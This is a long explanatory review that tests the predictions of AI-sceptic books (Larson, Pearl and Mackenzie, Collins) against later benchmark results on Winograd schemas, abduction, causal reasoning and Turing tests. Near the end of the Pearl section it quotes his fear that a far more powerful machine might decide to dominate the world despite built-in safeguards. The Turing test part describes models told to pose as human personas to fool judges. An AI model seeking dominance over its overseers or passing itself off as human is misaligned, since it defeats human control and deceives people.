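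Levesque's best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Another version replaces "large" with "small". A reader can solve the schema as follows.

1. "It" could be the trophy or the suitcase, and the grammar allows both.
2. An object fails to fit in a container if the object is too large or the container is too small.
3. With "large", "it" must therefore be the trophy, and with "small" it must be the suitcase.

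The pairing keeps simple tricks from working. A program that always picks the nearest noun, for example, will get one version right and the other wrong. Since the organisers choose one version of each pair at random, the program should score about 50%.

Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve from the meanings of single words or from how often words occur together. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails because pills cannot be pregnant. A sentence about a racing car and a school bus fails because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. These rules made good schemas hard to write, and Davis managed about three an hour in the summer of 2010. The standard collection grew to 285 sentences, but researchers often report scores on only the first 273.

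Levesque defended the test in a 2017 book for general readers, *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*. He argued that a program could pass the Turing test by faking intelligence. He also argued that learning from large amounts of data would not prepare a machine for situations that depart from past patterns, such as a washed-out bridge. He favoured the older approach of giving machines knowledge in symbolic form, and warned against letting systems without common sense make decisions that require it.

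The test's designers argued that only a system capable of "thinking in the full-bodied sense" could pass, according to *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Browning and LeCun, 2023). The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a score close to the human range of 92–96%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) reports that nobody won the prize and that it was withdrawn in 2018.

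In the only contest, held in 2016, six entrants faced a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, mostly of the kind found in children's books. The best entrant scored 58%, and nobody qualified for the round that used the real schemas. Most of the systems relied on hand-coded knowledge, but only the knowledge needed for the organisers' published examples. After the contest, scores on the 273 schema sentences rose very quickly.

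| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A program by Ali Emami and colleagues that searched the web for similar situations | 57.1% |
| June 2018 | Language models from Google Brain | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | A language model that Vid Kocijan and colleagues trained further on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | A language model that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained further on WinoGrande | 90.1% |

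Sakaguchi's team at the Allen Institute for AI collected WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems, because the original test was becoming too easy. They paid people online to write the sentences, then used software to remove problems that a program could solve by word association. MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language* presented the work as evidence that machines did not really understand what they read or wrote. The best model at first scored 79.1%, compared with 94.0% for people.

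By March 2023 GPT-4 had scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing five examples. People still scored higher in April 2024, according to Miranda-Saavedra's *Generative AI models and the quest for human-level artificial intelligence* (2024). Developers have since largely moved on to other tests, and there appears to be no published score for the leading models of late 2026. The remaining gap may not mean much, because Kocijan and colleagues found that many WinoGrande problems are flawed and fall far short of Levesque's rules.

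### Was Larson's account out of date?

In a review that Mind Matters quotes, the information theorist William Dembski summarizes the book as saying that Winograd schemas remained "opaque to machines", which did "no better than chance". Larson himself may have been more careful. Dembski's summary is roughly right about the 2016 contest but badly wrong about April 2021, since a model had scored 90.1% seventeen months earlier.

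That model had trained on tens of thousands of similar problems, so it may have merely learned the test. GPT-3's result is harder to dismiss because it scored 88.3% on the same 273 sentences in May 2020 without any special training or examples. Nearly half of the sentences overlapped with its training data, but when its developers removed those, the score fell by only 2.6 percentage points.

Larson was still using pronoun puzzles as evidence in November 2021. Mind Matters (2021), reporting on his talk at a technology conference, gives an example in which a speaker tells an audience that, although computers do impressive things, "they will be sorry if they bought one of this year's models". The report adds that computers find such questions incredibly hard. Sceptics had been citing old results for some time. Mind Matters' unsigned article *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth* (2020) said that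 the challenge had ended in 2016 because a Google Brain team scored only about 60%. The article confused the contest with Google Brain's 2018 work, and it came out three months after the 90.1% result.

### What the defeat proved

Kocijan and colleagues declared the challenge defeated but did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense. They thought the test was easy for people and easy to mark but failed to measure common-sense reasoning, and they blamed their own assumption that a machine would have to solve the problems as people do. Mitchell's teacher Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the challenge would produce ingenious tricks and no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, had predicted that a clever graduate student would solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he produced one of the first systems to score well above chance.

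Good evidence supports part of this view. About 14% of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association, and some models that chose the right answer could not pick the right explanation for it. Han, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge*, rewrote schemas so that word associations pointed to the wrong answer, and the models they tested did much worse. An invented example is "The gangsters refused the pacifists a permit because they feared violence." The logic is the same as in Winograd's original, but "feared violence" now suggests the pacifists, who are the wrong answer.

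People may also rely on associations. In *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, Studdiford and Lupyan put probing questions to both people and models, because a correct answer from a person doesn't prove understanding either.

The paper's conclusion also does little to support Larson's claim. He held that working out what a pronoun refers to requires abduction, while Kocijan and colleagues concluded that a system can do it without common-sense reasoning. If they are right, handling language requires less of a machine than Larson thought; otherwise, the models have some of the reasoning he said they could not have.

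They suggested that it would be better to test whether a system can read a long document and answer open questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely, though not always reliably.

### Direct tests of abduction

Researchers have also tested abduction without relying on pronouns. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2020), Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues gave systems the beginning and end of a short story and asked which of two explanations fitted better. In one example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work and comes home to a mess. A burglar would explain the mess, but a gust of wind at her office would not. People chose correctly 91.4% of the time and the best model 68.9%. By March 2021, a month before Larson's book came out, a deep-learning model from Nicholas Lourie and colleagues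 had reached 87.3% (*UNICORN on RAINBOW*).

Larson was most impressed by the ability to think of an explanation, which is much harder than choosing between two. Medical diagnosis is a better test of that ability. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. OpenAI's o3 started with a short description of each patient and had to ask questions, order tests and name the disease without a list of options. It was right in nearly 79% of cases. Experienced general doctors were right in about 20%, but they had to work without reference books or colleagues, and many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. The comparison therefore exaggerates the model's advantage, but o3 could not have scored so well without proposing plausible explanations.

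Models did worse on Elenchos, a test introduced in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026), in which a model has to infer a hidden hypothesis that explains observed behaviour. The models could recognise signs of the hypothesis without identifying it. Good abductive reasoning also requires recognising when there is nothing to explain. In his 2023 talk, Larson said that ChatGPT correctly inferred that a woman had shot her co-workers because she had been suspended from her job, but that it also tended to invent causal links between unrelated events.

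The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that machine learning cannot produce explanations at all. Models can choose between everyday explanations and suggest good ones in medicine. They are less dependable when they have to find a hidden cause or reject a false one.

### Proofs and research proposals

Larson also wrote that inductive AI lacked the general intelligence "necessary to make any real intellectual advance". Two mathematical results from 2026 severely test this claim. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which people had settled in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the models found the proof on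 18 October and that a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which may take more persistence than insight to find, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

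A finished proof is pure deduction, but a mathematician can't choose which intermediate results to aim for by deduction alone. Someone has to guess that a route will work and then try it, much as Poe's detective Dupin guessed that the killer was an orangutan. Larson's strongest reply would be that mathematics resembles chess or Go, which he described as worlds "closed by rules". A model can use a proof checker to find out exactly when it has succeeded, so thousands of bad guesses do little harm, whereas a doctor or a historian has no such checker.

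In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested research planning by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model barely did better than chance. In November, Sarah Wang ran the test on three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

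The test is small, and it relies on experts' opinions, some of which may turn out to be mistaken. Still, although the models of late 2026 can solve mathematical problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, they are poor at judging which ideas are worth pursuing when they get no feedback on whether they are right. That kind of judgment is close to what Larson meant by abduction, and the models' weakness at it is the best remaining evidence for his view.

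### Larson's response to language models

Larson has admitted more than most of the sceptics. In October 2023 he said ChatGPT had taken him by surprise, and Horgan notes that it had overcome obstacles sooner than the book predicted. Larson still thought it would probably not lead to superintelligence. He called its absurd errors a "fatal" flaw because nobody could predict which questions would cause them.

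By 2026 Larson had almost completely conceded the point about language. In *After AI*, he recounts that Anthropic trained a model on his book, over which he has joined a lawsuit, and that the model "impressively went about answering the hard natural language questions" in it. He does not dismiss its answers because it had trained on the book. He describes the new systems as a huge leap in his own field and credits the transformer's attention mechanism and enormous amounts of computing power and text.

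Larson now complains that the achievement has taught researchers nothing interesting about human intelligence. That may be true, but his 2021 book made a different claim, that progress would require a fundamental discovery. He now calls the attention mechanism "a tweak", and Google researchers had published it four years before his book came out. If a tweak and more computing power were enough for conversation, conversation did not require such a discovery.

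Larson has not abandoned the premise about induction. The publisher's description of his next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with Ng, still says that most leading models rely on "statistical induction at scale". The claim about methods in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* has failed for conversation, for the language puzzles he offered as evidence, and for intellectual advances in mathematics. It has held so far for general intelligence, since no system yet has the full range of human abilities.

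### Why Larson did not fear superintelligence

Larson concluded that superintelligence was a myth, at least as something inevitable or already on its way, mainly because he thought current AI was inductive, general intelligence needed abduction, and nobody had "the slightest clue" how to get from one to the other. He did not argue that a superintelligent machine would be harmless. In the final chapter he argued that the problem of aligning AI with human purposes arose because people had given authority to "mindless machines" whose limits now mattered, such as a self-driving car that rammed a bus while avoiding a pylon. He rejected Russell's view that it arose because machines were quickly becoming smarter. He also worried about the myth itself, which he thought led scientists to rely on data and computing power and to undervalue individual thinkers. In his 2023 talk he added disinformation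 and autonomous weapons to the real dangers, and complained that stories about malevolent conscious machines distracted people from such dangers.

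## Pearl and Mackenzie, The Book of Why (2018): data alone cannot answer causal questions

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie argued that nobody can learn what causes what from observation alone, however much they observe. They stated this precisely enough for a mathematical proof, whereas Larson's related case against machine learning, made three years later, suffered from a loose definition of abduction. Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, partly for his work on causal reasoning.

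### The ladder of causation

Pearl and Mackenzie arranged questions on a ladder with three rungs. One of their examples is a shop that sells toothpaste and dental floss.

| Rung | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seeing (association) | What does one fact tell us about another? | How likely is a customer who buys toothpaste to buy floss as well? |
| 2. Doing (intervention) | What will happen if we act? | What will happen to floss sales if we double the price of toothpaste? |
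| 3. Imagining (counterfactuals) | What would have happened otherwise? | Would a customer who bought toothpaste still have bought it at twice the price? |

On rung one, *P*(*y* | *x*) means the probability of *y* given that we see *x*. On rung two, *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) means the probability of *y* if we make *x* happen. These probabilities can differ. In an essay for The Wall Street Journal, Pearl and Mackenzie imagined an automated shop manager called Charlie that learns from old sales records and raises the price of toothpaste. Sales of toothpaste, floss and even cookies fall. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so the records did not show that customers would go elsewhere.

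Another of their examples is a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, and soldiers A and B both fire. Either shot would kill the prisoner. If we see A fire, we can conclude that B fired too, because both obey the captain. But if A decides to fire without a signal, the prisoner still dies, but B probably does not fire. A computer can work this out from a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. It deletes the arrow from the captain to A, sets A to "fires" and follows the remaining arrows.

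The same method answers the counterfactual question of whether a dead prisoner would have lived if A had refused to shoot. His death shows that the captain gave the signal. The computer keeps that fact, deletes the arrow to A and sets A to "does not fire". B still fires, so the prisoner still dies. A reporter who attended hundreds of executions could not learn this from the records alone, because they include no case where B fired and A did not.

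Pearl and Mackenzie proposed a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine receives a simple story in any convenient form and answers causal questions about it. They thought a machine could not cheat with a list of stored answers, because a story with only ten yes-or-no variables allows about 30 million questions. The machine would need a compact representation of the story, and causal diagrams were the only kind they knew of that worked.

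### One set of records, two effects

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a small numerical example of the gap between seeing and doing. In the example, half of all patients take a drug. The recovery rate is 50% both among those who take it and among those who do not, so the drug looks useless.

Suppose two hidden factors determine which patients in these records take the drug and which recover. Each factor is present in half of the patients, independently of the other. In world 1, patients with the first factor take the drug and patients with the second recover. In world 2, patients take the drug if they have both factors or neither. They recover if they have the first factor, or if they have only the second and take the drug.

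| Hidden factors (a quarter of patients each) | World 1 | World 2 | World 2 if everyone takes the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Drug, recovers | Drug, recovers | Recovers |
| First only | Drug, does not recover | No drug, recovers | Recovers |
| Second only | No drug, recovers | No drug, does not recover | Recovers |
| Neither | No drug, does not recover | Drug, does not recover | Does not recover |

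Both worlds produce identical records, but *P*(recovery | do(drug)) is 1/2 in world 1 and 3/4 in world 2. The benefit in world 2 doesn't appear in the records because the only patients the drug would help never take it.

An experiment that gave the drug to patients at random would tell the two worlds apart, but experiments also have limits. Suppose a trial finds that half of the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The trial cannot show which is true, so it cannot show whether a patient who took the drug and did not recover would have recovered without it.

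### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are normal. Their theorem concerns structural causal models, which have four parts:

- *V*, the variables that we can observe, such as taking the drug and recovering
- *U*, the hidden background factors
- *F*, a set of functions, one for each variable in *V*, that calculate its value from its causes
- *P*(*U*), the probabilities of the hidden factors

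Anyone who knows all four parts can answer questions on every rung. To find the effect of an intervention, we replace the function for *X* with the fixed value *x*. We then add up the probabilities of all the hidden states *u* that now lead to *y*:

*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*u*), over every *u* for which *Y*ₓ(*u*) = *y*

Usually we have only data, and many models may fit them. Write *M* ∼ᵢ *M*′ if two models with the same observable variables agree on every statement at rung *i*. For the true model *M*\*, a higher rung *j* "collapses" to a lower rung *i* if

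*M*\* ∼ᵢ *M* implies *M*\* ∼ⱼ *M*, for every model *M*.

In words, complete knowledge of the lower rung would settle every question on the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem is that this almost never happens:

μ({*M*\* : some rung collapses to a lower one}) = 0

Here μ measures volume in the space of possible models, treating models that agree on all three rungs as the same model. If we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse would be zero. Rung two never collapses to rung one, so the "almost" is needed only for rungs two and three.

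The proof allows hidden common causes but assumes no causal loops and finitely many observable variables, each with finitely many values. It also assumes that we know nothing about the true model except the data. If we know part of the causal diagram, we can sometimes use rules that Pearl developed to calculate the effect of an intervention from observations. Without such knowledge, more data and computing power do not help, and people face the same limit as machines.

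### What the book claimed about machines

The theorem came after the book and does not establish what information is available to any particular machine. Pearl and Mackenzie went further and placed "present-day learning machines squarely on rung one", as quoted in a review on the website AIWS. They also wrote that deep-learning systems would never answer questions about interventions as long as they used only rung-one data and had no causal model.

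Those two conditions make the second claim much narrower than it sounds, but Pearl also made broader claims. In an article for computer scientists, Pearl (2018) described seven tasks as "beyond reach of associational learning systems" but possible with causal models. According to ACCU's review for programmers, the book's last chapter argues that automated reasoning with causal diagrams is the key to progress on general intelligence.

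Pearl and Mackenzie slightly underrated existing machines even in 2018. They put Go programs on rung one because the programs learn from records of past games. But AlphaGo also played against itself, so it could try a move and see what followed. Bareinboim and colleagues list this method, reinforcement learning, as an example of rung two.

Pearl and Mackenzie expected machines to get causal knowledge from a mixture of experiments, observation and help from a programmer. They did not list reading, which turned out to be the most important source.

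### Cause and effect from names alone

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave models pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. Earlier programs had tried to infer this from measurements. GPT-4 received only the variables' names and was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. On multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, it scored 92%, a gain of 20 points.

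People can learn that altitude affects temperature without analysing data, because many texts explain it. Matej Zečević and colleagues therefore called language models "causal parrots". According to *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024), they meant that models recite causal knowledge from their training text without understanding the causes at work. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues reached a similar but more practical conclusion in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (2023), which was that models could answer questions from existing knowledge, as a group of experts might, but could not yet discover new causal knowledge.

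The objection applies well to the test of cause-effect pairs. A test of whether a model can do more than recite has to use causal relationships that no text describes.

### CLadder

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with stories that a program writes. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), the program combines a causal diagram of yes-or-no variables with a question from one of the three rungs, calculates the answer and turns the problem into English. In some versions the variables have nonsense names, and in others the causal relationships contradict common sense. A model that only repeats causal claims from its training text should do badly on both.

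Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions to avoid items that models had memorised. They also trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, using only surface features of each question, such as its length, a few of its numbers and whether it contained words like "not".

| Solver | All questions | Average effect of a treatment | Counterfactuals with fixed rules | Collider bias |
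|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 74.9% | 52.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 98.5% | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 81.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with medium reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 48.6% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on all four published sets, including those with nonsense names and unfamiliar causes. Clarke and colleagues still doubt that the models reason about causes. A solver can answer many treatment questions just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". Small language models scored over 94% after training on 16,000 published examples, and the leading models' training data may have included those examples too.

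Clarke and colleagues then deleted information that the calculation needs. Removing the background conditions and the description of the causal diagram lowered five leading models' scores by at most 4.2 percentage points. Even without any of the given probabilities, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero.

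This is strong evidence that a high CLadder score does not prove sound causal reasoning. But surface patterns do not explain the whole result. The random forest did no better than chance on counterfactuals with fixed rules, which resemble the firing-squad example, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.0% right. In collider-bias questions, the correct answer depends only on whether the question contains "not", so the random forest got them all right. GPT-5.6 Sol missed three in ten of these, so it probably had not learned CLadder's easiest shortcut. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points, and a model that had only memorised patterns should gain little from working through the steps.

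The models did much worse on CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning. All nine commercial models and settings that Clarke and colleagues tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The prompt asked for a one-word answer. It is odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, and that a random forest trained on CLadder's surface features scored 79.1%. The result is weak evidence about what the models can do until somebody repeats the test with a different prompt.

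### Exact answers and new conclusions

Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, but some questions in the CaLM benchmark also ask for a probability to four decimal places. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) found in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* that OpenAI's o3 got 55.4% of these right. They then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, with 14 billion weights, on 3,500 similar questions. Its score rose from 27.2% before any of their training to 93.5%.

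Some of the o3 answers marked wrong may be correct. In one example printed by Chen and colleagues, the question is whether high traffic congestion would have made an outcome more likely. The outcome has a probability of 0.4358 when congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high, so the correct answer is "No", but the answer key has "Yes". o3 scored 30% on questions of this type, its lowest result. Training on questions with the same key would teach a model to reproduce the mistake, so the comparison probably exaggerates the small model's advantage.

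CLadder and CaLM mostly give the model the facts it needs, so they do not test whether it can judge if the evidence justifies a causal conclusion at all. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) raises this objection against CLadder and similar tests. Corr2Cause, from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to testing that judgment. Each of its more than 200,000 problems lists the correlations among two to six variables and proposes a causal relationship, and the model must decide whether the relationship follows.

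Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. If there are no other variables and no effects that cancel out, A and B must both be causes of C. If all three correlate, several causal diagrams fit the data, so no such conclusion follows. The first inference is consistent with the theorem because it relies on assumptions as well as data.

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models in 2023, and none did well. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of valid conclusions a model accepted with the share of its accepted conclusions that were valid. GPT-4 accepted 47.7% of the valid conclusions, but only 20.9% of those it accepted were valid. Its F1 was 29.1, compared with 20.4 for random guessing. A smaller model reached 94.7 after training on the problems, but fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the proposed relationships, because it had mostly learned the wording.

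Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) later improved on this without new training. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, they broke the problem into the steps of a standard algorithm and asked models one question per step. All five models they tested improved, which suggests that part of the difficulty was organising a long argument. Later reasoning models do this much better than GPT-4 did.

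### Why these successes do not contradict the theorem

The theorem concerns data about the variables in the question, so a language model can get information from the higher rungs even though it learns by passively reading text. Hospital records of who took a drug and who recovered are rung-one data about the drug. A published report that patients randomly assigned the drug recovered more often is rung-two information. A coroner's finding that a driver would have survived with a seat belt is a rung-three statement. A model that reads all of these has much more to work with than the hospital records.

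The theorem still applies to the text. A model trained only on what people wrote cannot work out how their words would have changed if somebody had paid them to lie. But people usually ask about things like drugs and seat belts, and researchers have already done many of the experiments needed to answer those questions.

Text also includes explanations of how to reason about causes, in Pearl's books, statistics courses and worked examples. A model can apply these methods to a new story, as the results with nonsense names suggest. Later training is closer to an experiment, because the model produces an answer and then receives a reward or not. A model still cannot extract causal effects from purely observational data when the data do not determine them.

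### Pearl's response

Pearl accepted much of this in 2023, when his co-author interviewed him for the American Statistical Association's magazine (Mackenzie 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). He said that he had been forced to reconsider his proof because he had overlooked the causal information in text, and that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He conceded more than he needed to, because the proof is still correct, although its premise about the data does not apply to language models.

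Pearl had also tried the firing squad example on ChatGPT. At first it only remarked on the danger of shooting people. After several more prompts, it explained that the prisoner would have died anyway because soldier B would have fired, and Pearl gave the answer an A+. But he insisted that ChatGPT "doesn't have a causal model itself" and would have to start again if given a story about inoculation with the same structure.

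That was a reasonable reading of a model that needed so much help. It fits the models of 2026 less well, since GPT-5.5 answers questions with the same structure about many subjects. It is also hard to reconcile with the book's argument that stored answers could never cover every possible question. If that argument is right, a machine that answers enough new questions must have some compact representation of the causes, even if nobody can draw it as a diagram.

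Pearl put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He thought a chess program could learn which of its moves worked but could infer nothing about a move it had not tried. But chess programs do estimate the value of untried moves from similar positions, though these estimates can be wrong.

Pearl has remained sceptical. According to a summary of the interview *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors". In The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he described the models as "a great surprise" but doubted that they would lead to human-level AI.

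### Grades

The causal hierarchy theorem has held. It is a mathematical proof, so no test of a language model could refute it.

The claim that deep-learning systems would never answer questions about interventions has also held as written, but only because it is limited to systems that use rung-one data alone. Language models use more than that, so the claim does not cover them.

The wider forecast, that a machine would need an explicit causal model to handle such questions, was wrong for questions about short stories and for problems that state the relevant facts. Developers do not build causal diagrams into language models. If the models have something equivalent in their weights, they learned it mostly from text, which would have surprised the book's readers. Whether a machine needs an explicit causal model to find new causes in raw data is still unsettled. The evidence there is thinner,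 and the theorem limits people as well as machines.

### Regret and moral machines

Pearl and Mackenzie hoped that causal models would make machines more moral as well as more intelligent. Their central idea was regret, in which a machine uses counterfactual reasoning to compare what happened with what would have happened if it had acted differently, and so learns to take responsibility for its choices. ACCU's review describes a related aim, machines that reason about their own errors and how to correct them. Pearl recalled in 2023 that he used to feel safe about AI, much as people trust education to turn most teenagers into decent adults. He still expected regret and responsibility to be part of human-level AI, but he no longer trusted them to keep it under control. He told Mackenzie that a machine millions of times more powerful than people might decide to dominate the world despite any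 safeguards they had built into it, and that he did not know how to begin to control one.

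## Collins, Artifictional Intelligence (2018): fluency requires living in a society

In *Artifictional Intelligence*, Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, doubted that a computer could learn enough by reading, but for a different reason from Pearl's. He thought that people leave much of what they know unwritten, and that newcomers pick it up by spending time with those who already know it.

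The book's two central claims appear in Conversational Leadership's *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*, a page of quotations. The first is that a computer must be a full member of ordinary human society, or "embedded" in it, as Collins puts it, to speak a natural language fluently, pass a severe Turing test and have the full intelligence of a person. The second is that gradual improvement of the techniques of 2018 will not make a computer such a member.

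### What people learn from each other

Collins thought intelligence belongs to societies more than to individual brains. In an interview with Richards, also titled *Artifictional Intelligence*, he gave the example of a cricket bat, which people can recognise only if they live in a society that has cricket.

Much of what a society knows is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to state it. Collins and Thorne's *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) describes scientists who tried to build a new kind of laser from circuit diagrams. They put the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench, and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser, which kept one wire short. They didn't need to know why this mattered, and the explanation appeared in print only later.

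Collins also drew on his 45 years of studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves. He twice passed as one of them in an imitation game, in which members of a group question a real member and an outsider and try to tell them apart. He calls this ability to talk like a specialist without doing the specialist's work "interactional expertise". It implies that conversation matters more to a learner than practice, or even than having much of a body. In a 2017 talk, *Artificial Intelligence, language and the net*, Collins pointed out that people with severe physical disabilities are as intelligent as anyone else.

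His success may be a problem for the book's argument, because if an outsider can learn to talk like a physicist without doing any physics, a machine might learn to do the same from what physicists write. Collins answers that physicists tell each other a great deal that they leave out of their papers.

### "I field at short leg"

Collins had Google Translate turn "I field at short leg" into several languages and back into English, as Baum (2020) recounts in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book. Short leg is a cricket fielding position close to the batter. The sentence came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, which people speak in countries where cricket is popular. It came back from French as "I plant with short leg" and from Chinese as "I'm on short legs". According to Collins, the program could translate a phrase only if it was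 common in both languages.

The example shows a weakness in the translation software of 2018, but it is poor evidence that fixing it requires living in a society. When Baum repeated the Chinese test, the result was "I am in short leg field". Baum, an American who did not know what a short leg was, could still see that this was wrong, because "field" had changed from a verb to a noun. A model can also be trained on thousands of match reports and explanations of the rules. Apparently no one has published a test of Collins's sentence on a current model, though machine translation in general has improved greatly.

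Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviewed the book in July 2020, weeks after GPT-3 appeared. Baum thought Collins was probably right that deep learning could not master human language, and noted that Marcus and Davis had argued the same. But Baum doubted that a machine would have to take part in society as people do. About a decade earlier, Baum had asked experts on artificial general intelligence whether it would need a robot body, a virtual one, or only a way to exchange text or speech. Most thought that text or speech would probably be enough. Baum suspected they were right but found the question hard to resolve at the time. Baum's doubt that machines must take part in society has held up much better than the view, shared with Collins, that deep learning could not master language.

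### What a proper Turing test would need

In *Turing Test*, an article for The Conversation, Collins argued that no machine had passed a proper version of the test and none would in the foreseeable future. Turing had suggested that five minutes of questioning might be enough, which Collins thought was far too short. Collins also required the judge and the human player to share a culture, which the machine must imitate, a condition Turing had not worked out. He wanted to compare machines with the top few per cent of copy-editors and recommended questions based on Winograd schemas. Baum describes the version in Collins's book as a long examination by highly skilled judges who can ask about almost anything.

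Language models had largely solved the published Winograd schemas by the end of 2019, so Collins's recommended questions no longer set the "higher bar" he expected. Few researchers have tried long examinations by skilled judges. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, used panels of experts, and nobody won its grand prize before it ended around 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Later tests mostly used members of the public. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people played "Human or Not?", an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, players recognised it only 60% of the time.

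Two more careful experiments come closer to what Collins wanted. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran theirs at the University of California, San Diego. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran theirs in Finland, using a method Collins helped develop.

| | Collins's test | San Diego | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Highly skilled | Students and people recruited online | Volunteers from a university's list |
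| Length | Long | 5 minutes, and 15 in a repeat | 30 to 100 minutes |
| Questions | A wide range, including some that need knowledge of the physical world | Chosen by the judges | Chosen by the judges |
| Shared culture | Essential | The students shared a campus | Everyone used Finnish |

### Five minutes in San Diego

In Jones and Bergen's study, 126 students and 158 online participants played 1,023 games. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The researchers told some of the models to play a particular human character with a certain writing style. With these instructions, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of games and Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, in 56%. Without them, the figures were 36% and 38%.

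The judges also chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple patterns, as the human 23% of the time. Skilled judges would hardly ever make that mistake. The 73% is also a sign of poor judging. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that a perfect imitation of a person would win half of the games. A machine that wins more often must be benefiting from the judges' mistaken ideas about how people write.

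A longer version of the research appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026, with nearly 500 participants and a separate experiment with a 15-minute limit. The models could still pass as people, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The students did better than the online judges, possibly because they could ask about their campus. This fits Collins's view that a judge needs to share a culture with the human player, but the difference was small.

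### An hour in Finnish

Before the experiment, Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction that their model, ChatGPT 5.2, would fail. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Earlier research had also found that even Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had trouble passing as members of the majority. If fluency depends on belonging to a particular society, a model should have trouble too.

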